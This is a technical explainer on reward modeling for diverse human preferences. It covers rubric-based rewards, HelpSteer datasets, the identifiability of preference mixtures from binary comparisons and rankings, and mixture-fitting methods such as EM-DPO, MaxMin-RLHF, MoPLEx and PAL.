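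In 2025 and 2026, developers extended prompt-specific criteria into rubric-based rewards. An expert or a language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and another language model checks a response against them. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. For the question about sleep, a rubric might give 3 points for recommending a regular wake time, 2 for explaining when to see a doctor and 1 for staying under 100 words. A short answer that recommends a regular wake time but doesn't explain when to see a doctor would score 4 out of 6. A user who values brevity could raise the weight on length.

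UltraFeedback gave GPT-4 written standards, but they were the same for every prompt. A rubric written for one prompt can cover a concern that no general list would include, such as whether an answer on car-free streets considers disabled drivers. Someone still has to choose the criteria and their weights, and the model that checks answers against the rubric can misapply them.

Checking in words also takes a lot of computation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best reward models that wrote a critique before scoring reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark than RewardBench, compared with 82.4% for the best ordinary reward model, but they needed more than 100 times as much computation per judgment. Their critiques were free-form rather than rubric-based, but a model that explains its verdict on each criterion would need a similar amount of extra computation.

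### One choice compared with ten ratings

A binary choice has two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit of information. Scoring two responses on five attributes takes ten ratings. On a five-point scale, these have about 9.8 million possible combinations, so they could convey up to about 23 bits.

The practical gap is much smaller because the ratings overlap. In HelpSteer2, a response's correctness score predicts its helpfulness score with a typical error of only about 0.4 points. Coherence averages 3.64 out of 4, so it rarely distinguishes one response from another.

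Ratings describe the responses, while a choice shows what a person wants. In the example of the long and short responses, suppose a user who always picks the response with the higher reward picks the short one. Combined with the scores for correctness and verbosity, that single choice shows that the user's dislike of verbosity is more than a third as strong as their preference for correctness. Without the scores, a learner would know only which response the user preferred, and without the choice, it would know how the responses differ but not which one the user would pick.

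For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues compared ratings and choices directly, using graded preferences that raters gave alongside their attribute ratings of the same response pairs. They trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
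| Which response was better | 91.5 |
| Which was better, and by how much | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then graded preferences | 93.7 |

The four additional attributes did not improve accuracy, and binary labels alone came within 1.5 points of the best single kind of rating. The two formats also contained somewhat different information, since raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. These results concern predicting one agreed answer, so they don't test whether correctness and verbosity scores would help recover the preferences of people who disagree.

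The written reasons did not improve accuracy either. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to write a justification before naming the better response scored 88.1, while models trained in the same format to name only the better response scored 90.0. The team cautions that the dataset was small, with about 6,600 tasks, and that more structured reasons might work better.

Careful annotation seems to matter more than the format of the labels. In *HelpSteer2*, the same base model scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1 after training on the original HelpSteer, which had the same five attributes. Training on the binary comparisons in HH-RLHF gave 73.9. HelpSteer2 used more raters and stricter checks, but its responses also came from stronger and more varied models.

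That care takes a lot of labor. With three raters per response, HelpSteer2 has 30 scores for each pair, or about 320,000 in total. Since the team and Scale AI discarded about half the annotations, the raters must have produced roughly 640,000 scores. The preference version used three to five choices per pair.

Comparing the number of judgments probably overstates the difference in cost, since a rater has to read both responses either way. Wang and colleagues say that Scale AI set pay according to skill, region and other factors, but they don't publish an amount, so the costs can't be compared exactly in dollars.

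Using an AI rater removes most of this expense. Cui and colleagues chose GPT-4 largely because its feedback was cheaper and easier to scale than people's. Fine-grained labels are therefore expensive mainly when people provide them. The more serious concern with AI labels is that they may not represent anyone's values.

### The case against fixed attributes

Shen and colleagues' other objection is that detailed labels tie the data to a few predefined attributes. The weighted sum makes this precise, because two responses with the same score on every attribute have the same reward under any weights. Suppose one answer recommends expanding car-free streets and another recommends leaving them as they are, and both are equally correct, coherent, complex and long. No weights on those four attributes can represent the disagreement between a resident who agrees with the first answer and one who agrees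 with the second. The helpfulness score might reflect the disagreement, but only as an average over the raters.

Adding attributes helps only if they cover the missing concerns. Five of ArmoRM's 19 objectives are about computer code. Most of the others measure general quality or similar properties, such as truthfulness and instruction-following, and one measures safety. None concerns politics, religion or culture.

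Who does the rating also matters. HelpSteer2's raters all lived in the United States and its prompts were all in English, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. People in 77 countries and regions made the HelpSteer3 comparisons. But Wang and colleagues removed tasks on which even the three closest raters strongly disagreed, partly because such tasks might be "overly subjective". This filter is especially likely to remove questions that divide people along cultural lines.

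Correlated ratings cause a different problem, because they can make users with different values hard to tell apart by their choices. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so a user who cares only about helpfulness and one who cares only about correctness would rank most responses the same way. Five attributes can therefore provide far fewer than five independent ways for people to differ.

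A low correlation can also mislead. The 0.06 correlation for verbosity might mean that raters hardly cared about length. It might also mean that some liked long responses while others disliked them, or that the best length varied with the question. The averaged scores can't distinguish these cases.

AI judges introduce their own preferences into the data. Wang and colleagues point to evidence that GPT-4 favors its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the team compared their best reward model with a rival whose training data included judgments by GPT-4. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on test questions with human answers, but the rival led by 11 to 19 points on questions where GPT-4 had supplied the answers. The team thinks the rival's training data may explain this. If so, a reward model trained on AI labels can become much better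 at predicting the AI judge without becoming much better at predicting people.

### The advantage of names

The main reply to these objections is that people can examine and dispute a named attribute. The ArmoRM team could detect the bias toward length because verbosity had its own score. Anyone can read the correction and object to it, for instance on behalf of users who want long explanations. Because the 19 objectives are named, readers can also see what the list leaves out. A component fitted to binary comparisons has no name, so someone must first work out what it measures, although automatic methods for describing such data can help.

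Ratings also have a fixed scale. In HelpSteer2, a helpfulness score of 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so an auditor can search for every response below a chosen threshold. Bradley–Terry rewards have no such threshold because they are meaningful only relative to one another. For one model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they ranged from −33.5 to 2.65.

A score may not measure the quality it is named after. ArmoRM's honesty score predicts how GPT-4 would apply one particular definition of honesty. The team kept the helpfulness scores from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback separate because the judges had followed different definitions, so the model has two attributes called helpfulness that may differ.

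Looking inside the model has not yet shown whether ArmoRM's honesty score tracks honesty. *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far through a network's layers the reward gap between two responses reaches half its final size. In a conventional reward model, this happened about 90% of the way through. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair, which *reward-lens* attributes to the use of several objectives. This measurement shows where a preference forms, but checking the honesty score would still require people to judge the same responses.

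## What binary comparisons can reveal about subgroups

Without attribute scores, an algorithm has to infer from choices alone how people differ. This first requires identifiability, meaning that unlimited data would single out the true mixture. If two different populations would produce the same comparisons, no amount of data would let an algorithm tell them apart.

### Why opposite preferences cancel out

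*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that anonymous binary comparisons don't identify how preferences vary in a population. It assumes linear rewards, meaning that a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's numerical features, and each person has their own list of weights β. If d lists the differences between two responses' features, a person with weights β prefers the first response with probability σ(β·d), where β·d is the difference in reward.

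Their proof uses the case described earlier, in which two equal subgroups have opposite preferences. If half of the population has weights β and the other half has −β, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response is

½ σ(β·d) + ½ σ(−β·d) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The answer is the same for every β, so an even split over length looks exactly like an even split over politeness. The proof doesn't depend on linearity, since it works for any reward function r and its opposite, −r.

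An even split between exact opposites sounds like a rare coincidence, but the same cancellation happens inside uneven populations. Write σ(z) as ½ + s(z). The function s is odd, meaning that s(−z) = −s(z), so a person with weights −β moves the pooled percentage exactly as far as a person with weights β, in the other direction. If f(β) is the share of people with weights β, then

P(first preferred) = ½ + ½ Σ_β [f(β) − f(−β)] s(β·d).

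This formula depends on the population only through f(β) − f(−β), the asymmetric part of the distribution. Anonymous comparisons can therefore reveal at most the preferences of the people who would remain if we removed everyone who is indifferent and kept removing pairs of people with exactly opposite preferences until no such pairs were left.

Economists found the same limit in a related model of choices between two options. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) shows that observed choices can reveal the odd part of the distribution of preferences but never the even part. It then recovers the whole distribution by adding an assumption. It would be enough to assume that no preference occurs alongside its exact opposite, because then no preferences cancel each other out. This assumption is hard to accept for the contested questions that motivate pluralistic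 alignment.

### A divided population that looks mostly indifferent

Suppose one response argues for expanding car-free streets and another argues against it. In the first population, 60% of people give the argument for expansion a reward 2 higher, and 40% give the argument against it a reward 2 higher. In the second population, 20% give the argument for expansion a reward 2 higher, and the other 80% have no preference and pick at random. The shares of choices in favor of expansion are

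first population: 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576

second population: 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.576.

The two populations would match on every other pair too, because opposite preferences cancel out and leave the same 20% in both. Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, a developer couldn't tell whether 40% of people oppose the policy or nobody does. The remaining 80% of the second population could consist of two equal groups who disagree about something unrelated, such as whether an answer should be formal or casual. So the data may not reveal what people disagree about or how many of them disagree. Pairwise calibration, the goal Halpern and colleagues set for their mixtures, doesn't resolve this ambiguity because any mixture that reproduces the percentages satisfies it.

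Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add people who would rather not choose. Someone who considers two responses tied or incomparable still has to pick one if the interface offers only two buttons. Saravanan and colleagues assume that such a person flips a fair coin, and they describe each comparison by three numbers:

- μ is the average lean toward the first response, from −1 to 1. The share of people who choose that response is (1 + μ)/2.
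- τ is persistent disagreement, the variance of the lean from one person to another.
- α is the share of judgments that would have been ties, refusals or abstentions if the interface had allowed them.

Anonymous binary data determine μ exactly but only restrict α and τ, which must satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For every pair of α and τ within these limits, some population would produce the observed percentage.

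In the car-free example μ is 0.152, so as many as 85% of the judgments could be coin flips by people who wanted to abstain. Persistent disagreement could be zero, with everyone leaning slightly the same way, or as high as 0.98, with two groups holding nearly fixed opinions. Depending on the case, a developer would want to average out noise, fit separate components or ask a better question, but the comparisons don't show which response is right.

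### Two answers from one person

Linking comparisons made by the same person can distinguish between explanations that fit unlinked comparisons equally well. Suppose each person judges two pairs of responses about car-free streets, worded differently but with the same reward gap of 2.

| Probability | 60% for, 40% against | 20% for, 80% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A person favors expansion in one comparison | 0.576 | 0.576 |
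| A person favors expansion in both | 0.471 | 0.355 |
| One person's two answers conflict | 0.210 | 0.442 |
| Two different people's answers conflict | 0.488 | 0.488 |

The second row comes from squaring each group's probability before averaging: 0.6 × 0.881² + 0.4 × 0.119² = 0.471, and 0.2 × 0.881² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.355. Asking each person twice helps separate the populations because people with firm views are more likely to repeat their answer than indifferent people are. With about 75 people answering twice, the two figures would be two standard errors apart, whereas no number of people answering once would separate the populations.

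Saravanan and colleagues turn this into an exact formula. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, equals τ/2. The difference is 0.278 in the first population and 0.046 in the second. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their preferences. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent would look like someone with a firm preference, so the second question probably needs to be reworded or delayed.

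An abstain button reveals how many people wanted to abstain, which repeated answers don't. In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could decide when to average out noise, personalize or ask again. With anonymous choices alone, the rule did little better than chance. It reliably chose the right action only when it also had both repeated answers and answers from people who could abstain, with at most 64 of each per comparison. The simulated people behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on real annotators.

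### When anonymous comparisons are enough

Despite these counterexamples, anonymous comparisons can identify almost every mixture of two Bradley–Terry components, provided that people compare every pair from a shared set of at least five items. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*.

Five is the smallest number of items that gives at least as many observed probabilities as unknowns. With n items, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each gives one observed probability. Each of the two components has n − 1 unknown reward differences, and the weight is one more unknown, which makes 2n − 1 in total. Four items therefore give six probabilities for seven unknowns, while five items give ten for nine.

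| Items | Observed probabilities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrote the equations as polynomials and used computer algebra to examine one mixture over five items. The equations had exactly two solutions, which were the same mixture with the component labels swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to all five-item mixtures except a set of measure zero. Each additional item adds equations that determine its two rewards.

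A set of measure zero is like a line drawn on a plane, because a point chosen at random from the plane has no chance of landing on it. Statisticians call a model generically identifiable if identification fails only on such a set. Mixtures of two exactly opposed components are among the exceptions. A two-component mixture over five items has nine unknowns, and requiring the second component to be the reverse of the first leaves only five of them free. The car-free example confirms that identification fails for opposed components, since a 60–40 mixture of r and −r gives the same probability for every pair as a 20–80 mixture of r and indifference.

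The exceptions may matter more than their measure suggests, because a polarizing question pushes people's values toward opposite sides rather than scattering them randomly through a nine-dimensional space. Populations close to exact opposition are identifiable in principle but very hard to learn about in practice. Suppose two equal groups disagree about a pair of responses, one with a reward gap of 2 and the other with a gap of 1.8 in the opposite direction. Pooled together, 51.1% of their judgments would favor the first group's preferred response, and it would take about 7,800 judgments of that pair to put this share two standard errors from 50%. Even then, a developer would have found only a slight preference, which a single weak reward function would explain just as well.

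More components require more items. The same count for k components gives kn − 1 unknowns, and there are at least that many observed probabilities only when n is at least 2k + 1. Ten components would need at least 21 responses to the same prompt, and even that might not be enough, since the theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers only two components. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls mixtures of this kind "notoriously difficult to analyze".

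### Full rankings can fail too

A full ranking contains more information than scattered comparisons because every comparison within it comes from one person. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Each item ranks first with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, and each later position is filled the same way from the remaining items. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce components over m items is not identifiable when m ≤ 2k − 1. Two components therefore need at least four items, and the paper also proves that four are enough.

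In a small example based on their construction, three responses, A, B and C, answer the same prompt, and everyone is indifferent between B and C. Groups differ only in how often they rank A first. Someone with no preference would rank A first a third of the time.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| First population | 69.6% of people, who rank A first 30% of the time | 30.4% of people, who rank A first 70% of the time |
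| Second population | 80.4% of people, who rank A first 50% of the time | 19.6% of people, who rank A first 10% of the time |

Each of the six possible rankings is as common in one population as in the other. In both, A comes first in 42.1% of rankings, second in 30.0% and last in 27.9%. But the first population has a minority that is enthusiastic about A, while the second has a minority that strongly dislikes it.

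Such pairs exist because B and C are interchangeable, so the probability of a ranking depends only on A's position, and three probabilities describe each group completely. Any four lists of three numbers are linearly dependent, so some weighted combination of them sums to zero. Zhao and colleagues show how to choose the lists so that two have positive weights and two have negative ones. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures with the same ranking probabilities. The general proof applies the same argument to 2k lists of at most 2k − 1 numbers.

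Full rankings of three items fail to identify mixtures while binary comparisons of five succeed, because the theorems use different standards as well as different numbers of items. Zhao and colleagues count a model as non-identifiable if even one mixture produces the same distribution of rankings as a different mixture, whereas Zhang and colleagues ignore exceptions of measure zero. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, under the looser standard, rankings of six items identify two components, rankings of eight identify up to six, and rankings of ten identify up to 24.

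Researchers studying an Irish election fitted four components to voters' rankings of five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. Strict identifiability with four components requires at least eight candidates, and the theorem for generic identifiability requires at least six. Zhao and colleagues point out that a quite different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well. They don't show that such a set exists, but they argue that anyone who interprets the blocs should address the possibility.

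*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) extends the strict results to rankings of only some of the items. Two components are not identifiable from comparisons of two items or rankings of three alone, but rankings of four items at a time are enough. Lists of each person's top two items combined with binary comparisons are also enough, which suggests that a modest amount of richer data can supply the information a large binary dataset lacks.

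### Two responses per prompt

Most preference datasets for language models are further from these conditions than any of the examples above. They contain many prompts with only two responses each, and nobody compares responses to different prompts. For two components, each new prompt adds one probability and two unknown reward gaps. With 1,000 prompts there would be 1,000 equations and 2,001 unknowns, and more prompts would widen the difference. If only one person judges each pair, the data contain a single choice drawn from the probability, not the probability itself.

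Fitting a mixture to such data works only if something connects the prompts. A reward model connects them by using the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns about brevity on one prompt affects its scores on others. If rewards are linear in 100 features, two components have 201 unknowns however many prompts there are. The components then depend on the assumption that people's preferences carry over between prompts in the way the shared parameters imply. Exactly opposite preferences still cancel out even with linear rewards, which the lemma of Chidambaram and colleagues already assumes.

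Shirali and colleagues prove two impossibility results for data without information about annotators. According to the first, Proposition 5.1, no method can in general learn how responses rank by average reward when a population has at least two types of people judging at least two responses.

The share of choices a response wins doesn't determine whether it has the higher average reward. In the earlier example, the offensive response won 56% of the choices despite having the lower average reward. It would also win 56% if everybody's reward for it were 0.24 higher than for the alternative, and then it would have the higher average.

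No M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of the reward gap across people, a measure of how much they disagree (Proposition 5.2). An M-estimator minimizes an average loss over the data, as nearly all reward-model training does, and an estimate is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as data accumulate. In the car-free example, the variance is 3.84 in the divided population and 0.64 in the mostly indifferent one, although their anonymous comparisons are identical.

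These propositions rule out a method that works for every population. They don't contradict the positive result for two components and five items, which assumes the number of components and sets aside the exceptional cases. Further assumptions about rewards can also help, as a series expansion of the logistic function shows:

σ(z) = ½ + z/4 − z³/48 + …

When two responses are nearly identical, the reward gap z is small and the pooled share is close to ½ plus a quarter of the average gap. If rewards are linear and the data include enough of these pairs, the average reward can be learned. But an average gap of 0.04 moves the share only from 50% to 51%, so each estimate takes thousands of judgments. After the constant ½, the expansion contains only odd powers of z, so the comparisons provide no estimate of the average of z², which the variance depends on.

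### Using paired answers

Chidambaram and colleagues show that if rewards are linear in a set of features and one person's comparisons vary in every feature, that person's choice probabilities determine the weight they give each feature. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, which could be in the thousands for a realistic reward model. The result also assumes these probabilities are known, but a single answer to each question shows only which option the person chose.

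Shirali and colleagues ask for much less, just two comparisons from each person, which can be about different prompts. They train a model to predict how likely one person is to make a given pair of choices. Asking this model about the same comparison twice gives J₁, the probability that a person would choose a particular response both times, and J₂, the probability that they would choose it the first time but not the second. The variance of the reward gap is then approximately

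V ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(average gap)²,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. For the two car-free populations, the formula gives 2.4 and 0.40. Both are well below the true values of 3.84 and 0.64, because the formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line, but they leave no doubt about which population is more divided.

Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO, so that the policy moves closer to the one that maximizes average reward. They tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three equal groups of people. Average reward was highest at two separate positions, but ordinary DPO favored a compromise between them. The corrected version favored the two positions, and did so more strongly when the correction was larger. The method estimates how much people disagree on each pair, which is enough to improve a single policy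 but doesn't produce a reward function for each group.

If a developer knows the groups and can get an answer from each one on every pair, they can learn the average reward exactly. The probability that all groups choose the first response, divided by the probability that all choose the second, equals e raised to the sum of their reward gaps. A loss that uses only the comparisons on which all groups agree therefore recovers the average.

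Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains a policy directly and finds the right answer must discard every comparison on which the groups disagree. This can waste a lot of data. For example, if three groups have reward gaps of 2, 2 and −1 between two responses, they would agree on only 22% of comparisons.

An experiment on HH-RLHF tested this with three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies. The experiment avoided discarding data by drawing new answers from the simulated groups until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

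### Adding a third option

Asking each person to choose the best of three responses also prevents opposing preferences from canceling out. Suppose the argument for car-free streets appears with two other responses that everyone rates equally. Supporters give the argument a reward 2 higher than the others, and opponents give it a reward 2 lower. A supporter picks it with probability 0.787, an opponent with probability 0.063 and an indifferent person with probability 0.333. Compared with an indifferent person, a supporter raises the argument's share by more than an opponent lowers it. The divided population picks the argument 49.8% of the time and the mostly indifferent one picks it 42.4% of the time, so a single anonymous choice from each person is enough to tell the two populations apart.

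Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a general theorem that the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in 2012. It states that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of preferences, even with one choice per person, if several conditions hold:

- Rewards are linear in known features.
- Extreme preferences are not too common. (The technical requirement, Carleman's condition, ensures that the distribution's moments determine it.)
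- The options' features vary freely over a region around zero.
- The options people see are independent of their preferences.

The last condition fits annotators who receive random prompts, but it fits ordinary chatbot users less well because their questions probably depend on what they value. The theorem is compatible with Zhao and Xia's finding that rankings of three are too short, because Zhao and Xia treat each item's reward as a separate unknown, while Fox and colleagues connect the rewards through features and assume an unlimited variety of options.

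Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on 990 short phrases about personality, each scored on one of five traits. They created three types of simulated user. The first had weights of 3, 0, 2, 0 and −2.5 on the traits, the second had the opposite weights, and the third put weight only on the two traits that the others ignored. The first two types each made up 30% of users. Each user chose once, from either two or three phrases. The team trained several policies at once with their algorithm, EM-DPO, and measured how accurately the best policy for each type predicted that type's preferences.

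| Training method | First type | Opposite type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option improved accuracy for the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but their accuracy was still about 18 points lower than with training on known types. The third option slightly reduced accuracy for the third type, for which a single policy did better than either version of EM-DPO.

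Some of the gain may be unrelated to identifiability, because choosing one of three phrases rejects two others and so provides more information than choosing between two. A simpler method that grouped users by the text of their responses also improved by one or two points with a third option.

### Adding responses that nobody ranked

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits mixtures of Plackett–Luce models to longer rankings and gives an example of what short rankings miss. In one population, half of the people rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In another population, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half rank them B, A, C, D. Any three of the responses appear in the same orders equally often in both populations, so rankings of three can't distinguish them. The populations differ in whether people who put A above B also put C above D. A full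 ranking shows this, and so would two comparisons from the same person, one of A with B and one of C with D.

In a synthetic test, Li and colleagues represented each response as a list of integers, one for each group, and had each group rank responses by its own integer. When there were three or four groups and each ranking compared only two responses, their algorithm assigned rankings to groups about as well as random guessing, even with 100,000 rankings. Accuracy rose as each ranking included more responses.

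Part of that rise would occur even if the algorithm knew every group's reward function. A binary choice has two outcomes, so it can indicate at most two of k equally common groups, and no method can assign more than 2/k of the choices to the correct group. That limit is 67% for three groups and 50% for four. The algorithm scored well below both limits, so it did fail to learn the groups' preferences.

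Annotators rarely rank many responses, so MoPLEx lengthens their rankings by generating extra responses with the original language model and placing them all below the ones that people ranked. To check whether the extra responses were in fact worse, Li and colleagues scored them with ranking models trained on the criteria in UltraFeedback. More than 81% scored below the existing responses, and none reached the top two. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some generated responses deserve a higher place.

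Li and colleagues also offer a proof that adding at least k responses makes a mixture of k components identifiable. The proof uses the probability that an added response comes first, but MoPLEx always puts added responses last, so this probability is never observed. The added responses come from a language model and their positions come from a fixed rule, so they contain no new information about people. Two populations that would produce the same original rankings would also produce the same extended rankings, so the added responses can't restore identifiability, though they might make training work better.

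On UltraFeedback, most of MoPLEx's improvement in predicting preferences came from parts of the method other than the extra responses in each ranking. The "groups" in this dataset are GPT-4's four scoring criteria, and each ranking covers four responses. MoPLEx predicted preferences with 75.0% accuracy with the extra responses and 70.7% without them, while mixtures of Bradley–Terry models reached at most 60.6%. MoPLEx also assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 27% for the Bradley–Terry mixtures.

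MoPLEx also assigned 57.1% of binary comparisons to the correct one of 12 demographic profiles in the Persona dataset, compared with 18% to 20% for the Bradley–Terry mixtures. If the profiles were equally common and judged the same kinds of responses, the highest possible accuracy would be 2/12, or about 17%. The 57.1% result must therefore depend on something besides the choices, such as unequal group sizes or prompts and responses that differ between profiles.

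## Fitting components to comparisons linked by person

When a dataset records which comparisons came from the same person, an algorithm can look for patterns across that person's answers. Some methods use those patterns to sort people into components. Others give each person a blend of shared reward functions, or condition the model on the person's past answers without using components.

### Expectation-maximization

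Developers would need to know which component each person belongs to before they could fit the components with ordinary training, but they would need the components to work out who probably belongs to each one. Expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical procedure from 1977, starts with a guess at the components, then alternates between estimating who belongs to each one and refitting the components using those estimates.

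Suppose a mixture has two components with equal weights, and someone has made three choices. The first component gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The second gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying each set gives the probability of all three choices together, which is 0.336 under the first component and 0.060 under the second. The probability that the person belongs to the first component, called their membership in it, is

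0.5 × 0.336 / (0.5 × 0.336 + 0.5 × 0.060) = 0.85.

The first choice alone would give 0.73, and the first two together 0.82. The third adds little because its probability is nearly the same under each component.

The algorithm then refits each component, counting each comparison in proportion to the membership of the person who made it. This person's three choices count 0.85 each toward the first component and 0.15 each toward the second. Each component's new weight is the average membership of everyone in the data. If that average is 0.55 for the first component, the same three choices would give a membership of 0.87 in the next round, even if the components stayed the same. The algorithm repeats these rounds until the results stop changing much.

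The number of answers needed to tell which component a person belongs to depends on how much the components disagree. Suppose two equally common groups each choose their preferred response 70% of the time, and they prefer opposite responses in every pair. Even with perfectly fitted components, an algorithm that assigned each person to the likelier group would be wrong for 30% of people after one answer, 22% after three, 10% after nine and about 1% after 31. If the groups disagreed on only one pair in five, reaching the same error rates would take about five times as many answers.

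### Hard and soft assignment

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version of EM as a first step toward a policy that protects the worst-off group. Its algorithm uses hard assignment, placing each person entirely in the component that best explains their choices. The person in the example would count fully toward the first component, whereas soft assignment would also count them toward the second, with a weight of 15%.

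The difference matters most when people give few answers. Suppose 100 people answer one question, each with a 60% chance of choosing response A, and 60 of them choose it. EM starts with one component that gives A a probability of 0.8 and another that gives it 0.3. Hard assignment puts the 60 people who chose A in the first component and the other 40 in the second. Refitting then changes the probabilities to 1 and 0, so the model describes two groups with firm and opposite views, even though all 100 people had the same chance of choosing A.

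Soft assignment moves the probabilities to 0.83 and 0.34 after one round, where they stay. Together with the new weights, they reproduce the 60% share exactly, but so would many other pairs of components. The result depends on the starting guess because one answer per person provides nothing to correct it. As people give more answers, memberships move toward 0 or 1 and the two methods become nearly the same.

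To test their algorithm, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 annotators with assigned preferences, split equally between two groups. They fitted two reward models, and by the fourth round the algorithm had placed every annotator in the right group. The researchers set the number of reward models to the true number of groups in advance, so the test doesn't show whether the algorithm could discover that number.

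The equal group sizes also made the task easier. In a separate test by the same researchers, a single reward model trained on two groups predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the other group was ten times larger. Finding such a small minority would be more useful than splitting a population in half, but probably harder.

EM-DPO, the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues, uses soft assignment. Each component is a policy, and DPO's formula converts the policy's probabilities into the chance of each choice. The refitting step is ordinary DPO, with each comparison weighted by the person's membership in the component. Each component can be a separate language model, so memory use can grow in proportion to the number of components.

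EM-DPO also needs a starting point that distinguishes the components. If it began with identical copies of one language model and equal weights, each person would belong equally to every copy, so all the copies would receive the same training and never separate. The team therefore starts from the output of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, but acknowledges that EM is sensitive to its starting point and can get stuck at a poor solution.

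### A test with four countries

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of national survey results on politics, religion, economics and related topics. They simulated 1,500 training users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. For each question, they drew the user's preferred answer at random, in proportion to how people in that user's country had answered, and treated another randomly chosen option as rejected.

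The algorithm had to find the national differences without country labels. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 73.0 |
| Users grouped by k-means | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 73.5 |
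| Separate models, countries known | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 74.0 |

EM-DPO did better than the single model for Britain and Pakistan but worse for Indonesia and Mexico, so its average was only half a point higher. Even separate models trained with the correct country labels gained only one point, so this test left little room for any method to improve accuracy.

The random answers limit accuracy too. On one question, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers, 13% opposed it and 3% gave no opinion. Even a model with exactly these percentages would get 9.5% of the simulated choices wrong, and it would make more mistakes on more evenly divided questions.

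EM-DPO did produce larger reward margins than the single model, meaning it favored the chosen answers more strongly. Its margins were even larger than those of the models trained with country labels, and the team suggests that EM-DPO may have found further structure within countries. But the simulation drew each answer independently from national percentages, so the simulated users had no consistent political outlook beyond their nationality. Since accuracy was no higher, the larger margins could simply reflect greater confidence.

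The scoring also gave EM-DPO an advantage. For each country, the researchers used whichever component had the largest margin on that country's evaluation data, a choice that wasn't possible with a single model. The test questions were rewordings of questions used in training, so the results don't show whether the components would predict opinions on new topics.

The team tried several numbers of components on validation data from every group. Accuracy showed no trend, but reward margins either peaked at four components or rose only slightly beyond that, so the team chose four, which matches the number of countries. But they also chose four for the personality dataset in the previous section, whose simulated users had only three types, so a number that gives good margins isn't a reliable count of subgroups.

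### Blends of shared prototypes

EM assumes that each person belongs to one component and estimates the probability of each. Someone whose tastes lie between two components fits neither, but given enough of their answers, EM will still assign nearly all the probability to one component. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) instead models each person as a blend of several shared prototypes.

PAL uses the ideal point model from psychology. It represents each response as a point in a space and gives each user an ideal point there. The closer a response is to the ideal point, the more the user likes it. A user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes:

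a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Kp_K.

The weights are never negative and sum to one. For example, suppose the space is a line from 0 for very short answers to 10 for very long ones, with one prototype at each end. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has an ideal point at 7. They would prefer a response at 8, which is 1 away, to a response at 5, which is 2 away. A user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has an ideal point at 4 and would prefer the response at 5.

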